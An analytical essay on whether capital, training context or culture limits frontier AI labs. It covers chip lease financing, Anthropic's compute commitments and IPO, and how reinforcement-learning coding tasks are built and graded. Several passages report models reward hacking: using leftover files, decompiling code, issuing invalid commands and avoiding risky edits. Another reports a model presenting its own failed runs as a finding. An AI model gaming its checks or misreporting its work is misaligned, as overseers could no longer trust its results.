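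Some suppliers also invest in the labs they supply. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic and perhaps $20 billion more later, while Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Critics call such deals circular, but even if Anthropic spent Amazon's full investment with Amazon, it would cover less than a quarter of that commitment.

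*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two more arrangements of this kind. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, so Anthropic could lose that money just when its growth disappoints. And $42 billion of notes from the chip company Broadcom cover Anthropic's chip rent, at 9 percent interest that is added to the debt instead of paid in cash. Anthropic therefore pays less cash now but owes more later, since a debt that compounds at 9 percent grows by 54 percent in five years.

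### The $34.5 billion chip lease

The best-documented financing arrangement funds more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom's help. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the flow of money.

Anthropic agreed to lease the chips for five years from AI XPV Platform, a special-purpose vehicle, which is a company that exists only for this deal. The company borrows money to buy the racks of chips, and Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the debt. Because the lease, the racks and the debt are all in one company, lenders know what they can claim if the rent stops.

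Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo lead the lenders, alongside Blackstone and several global banks. The lenders release the $34.5 billion in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the debt never gets far ahead of the equipment that secures it. Around $24 billion is due out by summer 2027. The lenders fall into three groups, or tranches.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's support |
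|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Any sale proceeds go to the lenders, and Broadcom then pays the A1 and A2 lenders what they are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. If the vehicle has drawn all $34.5 billion, Anthropic defaults before repaying any of it, and Broadcom chooses a sale, the losses, excluding interest and fees, would be divided as follows.

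| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 lenders lose | B lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $2.5 billion |
| $20 billion | $10 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion |
| $10 billion | $20 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion |
| Nothing | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |

This is harsher than anything likely to happen, since Anthropic should have repaid some of the early loans before the vehicle draws the last ones. But it shows why A2 lenders accept a modest rate. They lose money only if the racks are almost worthless or if Broadcom fails too.

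B lenders earn 2.75 percentage points more than A2 lenders. B lenders are repaid after A2 lenders and would want extra interest for that alone, so Epoch AI treats 2.75 points as the most that Broadcom's guarantee could be worth to lenders. That maximum equals $660 million a year on A2's $24 billion.

The gap also gives a rough idea of how likely lenders thought a default was. Treat A2 as safe, and assume that B lenders would lose everything in a default. They break even against A2 when the yearly chance of default, p, satisfies

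1.085 × (1 − p) = 1.0575

which gives a p of about 2.5 percent. If they expected to recover half their money, p would be about 5 percent. Lenders normally want a reward for bearing risk at all, so their real estimate was probably lower.

The gap doesn't show what it would cost Anthropic to borrow the whole $34.5 billion on its own credit. Investors lent $4.5 billion without a guarantee, but nobody has tested whether they would have lent the other $30 billion on the same terms, or at any interest rate.

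### Five data centres with Google behind the rent

A similar arrangement pays for the buildings that house the chips. At five sites, developers have set up project companies that borrowed a total of about $15.2 billion. Each company builds and owns a data centre and rents it to the cloud company Fluidstack, which supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The amounts below are Epoch AI's, and the last column divides the debt by the power available to the computers.

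| Site | Developer | Megawatts | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |

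Across the five sites, the debt averages about $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Including the chips raises the borrowing to roughly $45 billion for each gigawatt Anthropic gets to use, close to the $40 billion building cost mentioned earlier. At that rate, a lab that wants ten more gigawatts needs somebody to borrow about $450 billion.

Lenders at Lake Mariner earn 7.75 percent, two percentage points more than A2 lenders, even with Google's support. That support starts only when each lease does, and until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings. If Fluidstack later defaults, Google can either take over the lease or pay to end it. In return for its support, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

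The contracts also differ in length. Anthropic leases the chips for five years, Fluidstack rents Lake Mariner for at least ten, and some of Anthropic's power contracts last 20, according to Global Data Center Hub. So a second generation of chips, and a second round of lending to pay for them, will be needed long before the power contracts end.

### What Epoch concluded in August

Epoch AI's August 2026 study concluded that financing was unlikely to be the binding constraint, at least in the near term. Lenders had put up nearly $50 billion for a programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and they agreed to much of that lending before revenue rose sharply in 2026. Epoch reasoned that they should be willing to lend Anthropic considerably more now that it was larger. A record of paying rent on time would also reassure lenders who stayed out of the first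 deals.

Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone hope to repeat the chip deal on a much larger scale. They call it the first transaction on a platform meant to support more than 20 gigawatts for several labs, including OpenAI, through 2028.

The argument is good but limited, because these deals relied heavily on Broadcom's and Google's credit. Twenty gigawatts on the terms of the first deal would take up to $690 billion of debt for chips, and Broadcom would have to guarantee about $580 billion of it. Lenders accepted a $29 billion guarantee from Broadcom, but they might not accept one twenty times larger, and Broadcom's own shareholders might object first. Epoch also studied only financings that closed, so its evidence doesn't show how many others lenders turned down.

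### The lenders' autumn

By October, lenders to the AI boom were growing fearful and exasperated, according to Hoffman (2026) in *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips*. Ten days after that article, Elon Musk wrote in a post that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. He also predicted widespread failures among the "neoclouds", the specialist companies that rent out GPUs (quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). Musk's company SpaceX competes with the neoclouds for tenants, so he had reason to describe their prospects as bleak.

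Bond prices are better evidence. By mid-November, the unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, one of the best-known neoclouds, yielded around 15 percent, as Patience noted. Nvidia had helped neoclouds borrow by promising them support, but that week it said its support would be "disciplined and selective". Its commitments now take effect only once a neocloud has found its own financing and has capacity running, so they provide less help early on, when a company most needs a guarantor.

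Lenders hesitate for two main reasons, according to The Information's sponsored write-up of a panel with three neocloud executives. GPUs lose their value over about six years, while assets such as cable networks last for decades. Lenders also assume that a few giant customers account for nearly all the demand. The executives disputed both points. CoreWeave's Nick Robbins said chips two generations old still earned strong returns, and Charles Fisher, Lambda's finance chief, said Lambda had more than 10,000 customers on its public cloud.

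All three executives work for companies that rely on borrowing, so they have an interest in lenders agreeing with them. Lambda's 10,000 customers bring in only about a third of its revenue, which tends to support the lenders' view. Robbins also said that markets would always finance a contract with an investment-grade customer, meaning one that rating agencies consider unlikely to default. Nebius, for example, could borrow because Meta had promised to take any GPUs that Nebius failed to sell. A neocloud whose main customer is a young lab has no such promise to offer lenders unless a company like Google adds one.

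Investors were nervous too. In late September, according to press reports collected in *Running Dry* (Zitron, 2026), they expected Anthropic to be worth $2 trillion or more when it went public. A month later they expected $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion, and large institutions were urging the company to lower its target.

High interest rates alone would probably not stop a lab with unmet demand. Repaying a $10 billion equipment loan over five years in equal yearly instalments costs $2.36 billion a year at 5.75 percent, $2.54 billion at 8.5 percent and $2.98 billion at 15 percent. The highest rate therefore adds about a quarter to the annual cost at the lowest. H100 rents rose by more than that in the five months to March 2026, and the labs paid the increase. A refusal to lend at any rate would be more serious, because then no one would build the data centre.

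### Nine hundred billion dollars, not all of it firm

The damage from a refusal would depend on what Anthropic has signed. In September, Pau's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gave a total well below the $895.4 billion that Anthropic disclosed in its amended filing of 2 November. Some of the difference may be unannounced contracts. A further amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes.

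Anthropic expects to incur about half of that, $451.6 billion, before the end of 2030, and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. It owes $70.7 billion in the first twelve months, then an average of about $117 billion a year through 2030.

Some of the promises are firmer than others. The amounts in the table come from the 2 November filing, as reported by Sean, Patience and, for SpaceX, the Russian trade site ServerNews (2026).

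| Supplier | Commitment | How it could end or shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | Anthropic owes the minimum even if it uses less |
| SpaceX | $120.5 billion | Either side can give 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to put it right |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | If Microsoft breaches the contract or fails to deliver capacity |
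| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | If Nscale cannot find financing |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion | Anthropic already has the right to cancel |

The least firm part of the total is about $213.8 billion, according to the filing, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors. It comes from arrangements that somebody can already terminate, or that cannot start until a condition is met, such as the supplier finding money, a site or a permit. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of this by the end of September 2027.

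SpaceX's contracts are probably not in the $213.8 billion, since at full delivery Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, so its payments would pass $4.3 billion within two months. If so, the obligations could shrink by as much as $334 billion, or 37 percent of the total. Headlines about $900 billion of obligations overstate both what Anthropic must pay if demand is poor and the compute it can count on if demand is good.

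The notice period in Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is a good example. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) describes the first of two agreements, which covers more than 220,000 GPUs for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side can give notice on the first agreement from January 2027 and on the second from March, so Anthropic could lose the first site by early April and the second by the end of May. After those notice dates, Anthropic is only ever committed to three months' rent, or about $9 billion. Anthropic could use the clause to cut its spending in a slump, but SpaceX, which owns a rival lab, might use it to take back its chips in a boom. SpaceX would then lose a large share of its revenue, since Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was the unnamed customer behind 34.5 percent of SpaceX's third-quarter total.

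Lambda's contract has already run into problems. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic signs $35 bln computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia* reports that it runs for six years, and CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026) reports that it depends on a Texas data centre that Hut 8 is developing. The Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026) reported that Lambda had not completed the data centre on time, while Patience wrote that Lambda had missed a deadline for the lease. Neither blamed a lack of money. Anthropic disclosed that it had no present intention of cancelling the contract.

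Nscale is different because its contract depends directly on lenders. The company has promised only its best efforts to raise the money. The conditions on AMD's commitment to supply GPUs also include financing terms. Anthropic warned in the filing that if its partners' financing became unavailable or more expensive, its contracted capacity might arrive late, cost more, shrink or never arrive.

### The share sale

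Anthropic sold more than $90 billion of shares. It had planned to ask $70 to $78 a share but got $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026). Investors' doubts had lowered the price since September, but the company could still raise money.

The sale raised about $91.6 billion for Anthropic before fees, as Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November. Seven companies that profit when labs buy more compute (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC) bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately at the same price. The shares they bought carry almost no voting rights, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Suppliers' money is weaker evidence of confidence than the public's, since a supplier can gain from selling chips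 even if the shares do badly, but the public invested more than three times as much.

At the end of September, Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion from its banks. The share sale brings the total to about $264 billion, before fees and anything the company has spent since. That is 3.7 times the compute bill for the year to September 2027. Even if no revenue went toward compute, and compute payments after the first year were spread evenly, the money would last into 2029.

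Anthropic was not using up its capital quickly either. Mowshowitz found that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. So a shortage of money in its own accounts was not limiting Anthropic in December.

Anthropic's suppliers may still be short of capital, and it cannot use a data centre that its landlord was unable to finance. It could lend the landlord the money or pay rent in advance. But the money would come out of the reserve that allowed it to order ahead of demand, and shareholders normally expect a higher return than lenders do. A lab can afford far fewer data centres if it has to finance them than if it only has to pay rent.

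### OpenAI asks for thirty and gets eleven

OpenAI had more trouble raising money in the autumn. In late September it was aiming to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A month later it had raised $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, and it hoped to raise up to $20 billion more from wealthy families and individuals. Zitron took this as a sign that the money was running out. He said $11 billion would cover less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute costs, which is right if the company spends the $50 billion that Brockman forecast for 2026.

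OpenAI's position looks less desperate given Zitron's other figures. It had more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March. Since then Amazon has sent it $35 billion and SoftBank $30 billion. With the new $11 billion, that adds up to $149 billion, less whatever OpenAI has spent since March. The new valuation was also 47 percent higher than March's $852 billion. Investors refused to give OpenAI all the money it wanted at the valuation it asked for, but it might have raised the full sum at a lower one.

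Still, of the two companies, OpenAI is closer to a limit on capital. It has put off its own share sale until 2027, and it had been relying on outside money for longer. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, nearly half of which it paid to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A company in that position has to go back to investors when its bills require it, whatever the state of the market.

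Google DeepMind's parent can pay for compute out of its profits from search and advertising, so the lab doesn't have to persuade lenders. Epoch AI says lenders accept Google's guarantee partly because its income is varied. Google also supplies capital to a rival, Anthropic, as its shareholder, guarantor and landlord. Google DeepMind's capital depends on how much its parent will spare from other uses, and tight credit would help the lab by slowing rivals that have to borrow or rent compute from companies that borrow.

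### Evidence that would show capital binding

Capital is clearly the limit only when a supplier cancels or delays a lab's contracted capacity for lack of financing while the lab's customers are short of compute. If no customers were waiting, the cancellation might only mean that demand had weakened, as the unsold servers of late November suggest it may have for some buyers. A compute shortage without a failed financing might instead be due to slow construction or scarce memory.

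In November Anthropic's customers were still running into limits, so the second condition held, at least for Claude. The first had not clearly been met. CoreWeave's bond yields show that credit had become expensive for a neocloud, but not that any lab had lost a data centre because of it.

Nscale will probably provide the first real test of whether capital is the limit. Suppose SpaceX gives notice in January, and when Anthropic loses the first site in April, Claude's users are still hitting their caps and Nscale has not found its lenders. Capital would then be limiting Anthropic's growth, even with a quarter of a trillion dollars in hand. If Anthropic instead paid for Nscale's building and the capacity arrived on time, the lenders' refusal would have cost Anthropic money without slowing its growth.

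## The case that context is the limit

Even if Nscale finds its lenders and the chips arrive on time, Anthropic will still need tasks to train its models on. Reinforcement learning uses up tasks, and each task needs a check that distinguishes good attempts from bad ones. Midha argues that models improve fastest where such checks exist, and that the labs with access to work that their rivals cannot reach will win.

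Software meets both conditions unusually well. Programmers already write tests for their code, and many already give a model access to their files. Much of the public evidence about context therefore comes from coding, and a good deal of it comes from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor and trains its own models.

### One coding task, from repository to update

A typical training task starts from a repository, which holds a program's code and the history of changes to it. According to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and the start-ups that supply them, the task builder usually picks a point in that history when the program had a known bug and failed some of its tests. The builder copies the code from that point into a container, a sealed-off virtual computer with a programmer's usual tools, and adds a short request to fix the bug.

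The model makes several attempts, each in a fresh copy of the container. It reads files, edits them and runs commands. When it stops, a grading program runs the tests. In the simplest version, an attempt earns a reward of 1 if the tests that used to fail now pass and the others still pass, and 0 otherwise.

The training software compares the attempts with each other. In the method described in Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026),

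advantage of an attempt = its reward − the average reward of all attempts at that task

If two attempts out of eight pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, so that the steps in the successful attempts become more likely and those in the failed ones less likely.

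When all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A useful task is therefore hard but possible. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent. At 2 percent, a batch of 64 attempts will probably include at least one success:

1 − 0.98<sup>64</sup> ≈ 73 percent

A lab might discard a task as too easy once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time, so its stock of useful tasks shrinks as the model improves. Cursor used up its tasks even faster because it never trained Composer 2 on the same prompt twice.

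The check also has to be hard to fool. A model can raise its score without doing the task, for instance by finding the fix in later versions of the code that the builder forgot to remove. Engineers call this reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently put resistance to it first when they described a good task. The copy has to be realistic too, because a model can sometimes detect that it is running in a fake environment, as Federico Cassano of Cursor explained in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

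Cursor's results give some idea of what this work achieves. The company started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, trained it further on code, and ran reinforcement learning in close copies of its own product. Cursor ran all the tests below with its own software.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 76.8 |
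| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 66.5 |

The largest gain, 25 points, came on CursorBench, which consists of tasks from the working sessions of Cursor's engineers. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of bug fixes, the gain was under 9 points, and it is almost zero when measured from the 73.0 that Moonshot reports for Kimi. This fits Midha's view that a model improves most at the work it trains on. But some of the gain must have come from the extra training on code, and the table doesn't show how much came from that and how much from the reinforcement learning.

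### Furnaces and readers

One of Cursor's computing clusters can start more than 500 containers a second. Checks in a materials laboratory are much slower. Midha gave the example of Periodic Labs, the superconductor start-up where he works, which has robots in a 30,000-square-foot building in Menlo Park. In a laboratory like this, a model proposes a material, machines make a sample, and instruments take the measurement that serves as the reward.

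Suppose such a laboratory could make and test 100 samples a day. A batch of 64 attempts at one task would take most of a day. Extra chips would not speed up the furnaces and could help only indirectly, by ruling out bad ideas in simulation before anyone makes a sample.

Slow checks have some advantages for a lab that can afford them. A persuasive but wrong answer from a model will not pass a physical test for superconductivity, and rivals cannot download measurements that Periodic keeps private. The laboratory therefore gives Periodic the kind of context that Midha thinks wins, but the company still has to discover something that customers will pay for.

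By contrast, anyone can produce an essay in seconds, but readers do not agree on which essays are good. Midha told the class that models are terrible at long-form writing. He had asked Claude to expand his outline for a blog post, and a friend recognised the result as AI-written within 30 seconds. AMP's staff no longer send each other AI-generated documents.

Labs can ask people to rate essays, or have another model grade them against a rubric (a list of criteria). *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (Brown, 2026) discusses these model judges, rubrics derived from search results, and the use of real code changes as a guide. A rubric can cover whether an essay answers the question and gets its facts right, but it is harder to write one that covers whether anyone would want to read the essay. If the judge scores long essays too highly, training will produce long essays.

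Midha suggested looking for people with exceptional judgement, such as his college friend Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos. Sanderson can tell a good explanation from a bad one, but a training run may need millions of these judgements, more than one person can make.

How much context limits a lab depends on whether skill learned in one field carries over to another. Midha described one view that a good enough coding agent could build its own materials-science environment and train in it, so access to coding would eventually be enough. He finds another view closer to what he has seen, that reinforcement learning improves a model mainly on the kinds of task it practises. Similarly, one founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but the skill transfers less well to other work.

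Training on a narrow task can help a small model outperform a much larger one. In *How to Train Your Agent*, Corbitt (2025) trained a small open model to answer questions using a user's email. It reached 96 percent accuracy, while OpenAI's much larger o3 reached 90 percent. The training took about $80 of GPU time and a week of engineering. Corbitt's company sold this kind of training, and o3 had not been trained specifically for the task. But the result shows that a lab may need little compute once it has the right task and a reliable way to check answers.

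### What a task costs

A lab can collect tasks from its own products or partner with companies that know their own software best. Barber and Denain mention Anthropic's partnership with Benchling on biology workflows and OpenAI's with Shopify and Stripe on shopping, though the terms are not public. OpenAI also controls a subsidiary that places engineers inside customers' businesses and has $4 billion from outside investors. Such projects produce lists of real tasks and standards for grading them, and who may keep this material depends on the contract.

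Labs buy the rest or make it themselves. Data companies such as Mercor and Surge used to sell mainly the labour of human experts, who wrote and labelled examples. They now also sell whole training environments, competing with specialised start-ups. Barber and Denain collected these prices.

| What a lab buys | Usual price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website for practice | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
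| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. If Anthropic spent $1 billion entirely on tasks costing $200 to $2,000 each, it could buy between 500,000 and 5 million. Its revenue has multiplied since the report, so its current spending could be well above the planned amount.

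Running the tasks often costs more than buying them. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* values a model's output at $15 per million tokens, the price the lab could have sold it for. At that price, a 100,000-token attempt costs $1.50. If attempts become five times as long within a year, as Mechanize expected, each will cost $7.50. Barber and Denain cite Mechanize's estimate of about $2,400 in compute per task, which would pay for 320 attempts at $7.50 each.

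Cheap tasks can therefore be a false economy. Suppose a lab can pay $500 for a task with a 40 percent chance of being useless, or $1,500 for one with a 10 percent chance. Including $2,400 of compute, each useful task costs

($500 + $2,400) ÷ 0.6 ≈ $4,830 from the cheap supplier

($1,500 + $2,400) ÷ 0.9 ≈ $4,330 from the expensive one

Mechanize sells environments and would like labs to pay more for them, but the sum holds if its compute estimate is roughly right.

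If a shortage of tasks limits labs, they should be bidding up the price, yet most tasks cost less than the compute a lab spends on them. This may be because spending more does not quickly produce more good tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that the company would earn more if it could make enough good tasks, and that nothing else was holding it back. Experts are fairly easy to find, but someone has to manage them, check their work and make sure they are not handing it to a language model. A researcher at a lab complained that many copies of websites are too buggy to use.

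In 2025, labs still had enough good tasks to put a lot more compute into reinforcement learning. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of SemiAnalysis, credit that extra compute with the major gains in capability in the months before January. If tasks had been the tighter limit, the extra compute should have achieved much less.

Labs can also multiply the tasks they have. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. One method deletes a feature from a working program with good tests, asks the model to restore it, and uses the original tests to grade the result. The model engaged in reward hacking here too, recovering missing code from leftover files and by decompiling Java programs. Composer 2.5 still came close to the leaders on an independent index of coding agents. It cost $0.44 per task, against $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting, according to *Cursor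 Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. But deleting features works because programs come with tests, and there is no similar method for essays.

### Permission to learn

Labs already see an enormous amount of real work, but they are not free to train on all of it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all promise not to train on business customers' content by default. OpenAI trained on prompts from its business interface until it changed that default in March 2023.

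The rules for training on individuals' data have become looser. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking people with personal Claude accounts whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions, with the setting on by default. It keeps the data of those who agree for up to five years, instead of 30 days. The change did not cover business accounts or developers who pay by the token.

A lab therefore gets much of its money and much of its context from different people. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from per-token payments, which fall under the business rules. Someone with a $20 subscription may bring in little or no profit but allow the lab to learn from every session. Some customers want even less contact with the lab. Midha said foreign governments want models they can run themselves partly because the CLOUD Act lets the US government obtain data from American companies' servers abroad.

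Customers can also use their context without giving it to a lab. In June 2026 the hedge fund Bridgewater reported that the best general models scored about 50 percent on six kinds of document-sorting task that its investors find trivial. Expert-written prompts raised the scores, but not to 80 percent. Bridgewater then trained an open Chinese model on examples its experts had labelled. The trained model, which Bridgewater controls, scored 84.7 percent at about a fourteenth of the running cost.

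Companies that own a popular product can shut labs out too. Barber and Denain note that Amazon has sued Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocks most AI agents from its site.

The best-known dispute concerned Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool ran on Claude. In June 2025, while OpenAI was trying to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of the start-up's direct access to Claude at short notice. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to save it for lasting customers. Midha was not surprised because, as he told his class in the Frontier Systems lecture, OpenAI could have watched Claude help programmers and trained its own models on the answers. Anthropic gave up a customer to prevent that, although the loss was smaller because it could use the scarce compute for other customers.

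Cursor, by contrast, had plenty of context but too little compute. In *Cursor + SpaceXAI*, Wang, Bornstein and Casado (2026) report that its chief operating officer, Jordan Topoleski, called it "compute-starved". In April 2026 xAI's owner, SpaceX, obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Otherwise, it would owe Cursor $1.5 billion in cash and $8.5 billion in compute. Musk confirmed the purchase in June, and Topoleski said Cursor would get ten times more compute.

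Wang and colleagues work for Andreessen Horowitz, which invested in Cursor, and they present the story as a triumph. They also write that xAI had more compute than OpenAI or Anthropic, but Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 put xAI's compute at about a third of OpenAI's and half of Anthropic's. Still, xAI could spare a whole data centre for Anthropic in spring, so a lack of compute was clearly not holding back its coding models. For its $60 billion, SpaceX also got a product, its revenue and a staff who had trained a competitive model on a small budget, so it is impossible to say how much of the price was for the data.

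### Whether more users make a better model

Cursor has published the most direct measurements of what a model gains from live use. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. Cursor trained a new version on those reactions. It made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a rate 28 percent higher. The number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since

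0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01

If users had accepted a quarter of the old model's suggestions, the new model would have made about 28 percent fewer unwanted suggestions. So the gain came mostly from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, which does longer jobs. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can turn billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, update the model, test it and release a new version about every five hours. They tested the new model against the old one on different groups of users. The new model's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the code, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies, and it responded 10.3 percent faster.

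These gains are real but modest, and it takes a lot of users to find them. A common rule of thumb for the number of sessions needed to compare two versions is

sessions for each version ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the usual rate of some event and d is the change to detect. If users are dissatisfied in 10 percent of sessions, a 3.13 percent drop takes the rate to 9.69 percent, so d is 0.00313. Each version then needs about 147,000 sessions. A gain one-tenth as large would need 100 times as many, or nearly 15 million. A popular product can therefore detect improvements that a small one would miss, but its advantage buys less and less as the remaining improvements shrink. Training faces similar noise, which is why Jackson and colleagues need very large batches.

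Live feedback also invites reward hacking. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model began to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it asked questions to avoid making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that each hack works like a bug report. That is true of faults that users notice quickly, but a programmer may keep an edit and not find the bug in it until a month later.

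The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright have modelled competition between firms that learn from customer data. They distinguish learning across users, where one customer's data improves the product for everyone, from learning within a user, where a customer's data improves the product for that customer. In their model, the value of a lead in data depends on the shape of the learning curve.

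A leading lab's advantage in what it has learned from users can shrink even if its relative advantage in data does not. Suppose a lab with n million sessions has learned a share n ÷ (n + 1) of everything users can teach it. A leader with 8 million sessions has learned 89 percent, and a rival with 1 million has learned 50 percent. If both quadruple their sessions, they reach 97 and 80 percent. The leader still has eight times as much data, but its lead in learning has shrunk from 39 percentage points to 17.

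Labs may never reach the flat part of the curve, because the work keeps changing. The median task in the third edition of CursorBench is more than twice as large as in the first. Feedback on short edits is weak evidence of whether a model can finish a job that takes all day. When jobs are longer, the same number of users also give a lab fewer verdicts, although Jackson and colleagues expect each verdict to be clearer.

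A growing share of use may also be off limits for training shared models. Businesses brought in less than 20 percent of Cursor's revenue at the start of 2025 and almost 80 percent by the time of the SpaceX deal, according to Wang and colleagues. Businesses that forbid shared training might still let a lab improve a private model for them, and Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations. In Hagiu and Wright's terms, this is learning within a user, which makes the customer less likely to leave but does not improve the lab's next general model.

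Cursor's experiments support the claim that training on live use improves a model. However, they compare models before and after such training, so they do not test whether twice as many users would improve the model further. A better test would train one copy of a model on all the feedback and another on a tenth of it.

### Trying the models on Epoch's own work

Outside coding, Epoch AI has tested models on the jobs of its own staff. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher there, gave models three tasks from the organisation's work, and they failed all three. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) expanded the trial in October in *We tried to automate Epoch*, grading models by the standards Epoch applies to employees. The best performers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

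In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models and found that none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

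The pattern fits Midha's argument fairly well. In the October round, models did better on coding and data analysis, where results are easier to check, than on work that needed judgement. Fable 5.1 was so reliable at basic charts that Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

A lack of information about Epoch does not explain the failures. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style, and it still produced a cluttered design. In another task, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs in an experiment returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. The models could have avoided both mistakes without inside knowledge.

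The models may have lacked practice at this kind of work with someone to tell them when it was bad. OpenAI had given GPT-6 Astra some practice, which it describes as targeted training for professional environments. That training may have covered slides and spreadsheets better than research judgement, but we can't tell from Epoch's scores.

People often make up for a lack of practice by learning on the job, but models still seem to be poor at this. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found little evidence that models improved when they played the same complex board game repeatedly. If a model cannot learn a job from examples and its own mistakes, the lab has to train it for that job, using tasks and graders for each kind of work. A model that learned well from experience would make context much less scarce.

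Even a good check may not be enough if each attempt is expensive. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper the models had not seen. The researchers could measure success exactly, but the best attempts achieved only 15 percent of the published method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. If one attempt costs $2,000, a batch of 64 attempts at a single training task costs $128,000. A lab that wants to train on such research will need a lot of compute to get the context.

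## The case that culture is the limit

In 2020 OpenAI built the first very large language model, GPT-3, with a fraction of Google's money. Google seemed to have everything it needed to build one first. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it made its own AI chips. Context doesn't explain OpenAI's lead either, because GPT-3 learned mostly from text on the public web, which Google already had.

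Midha thinks everything else at a lab depends on its culture, according to Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic*, an automatic summary of his 20VC interview. He expects good algorithms to follow if a lab attracts researchers who believe in its mission, which may be why he no longer lists algorithms as a limit.

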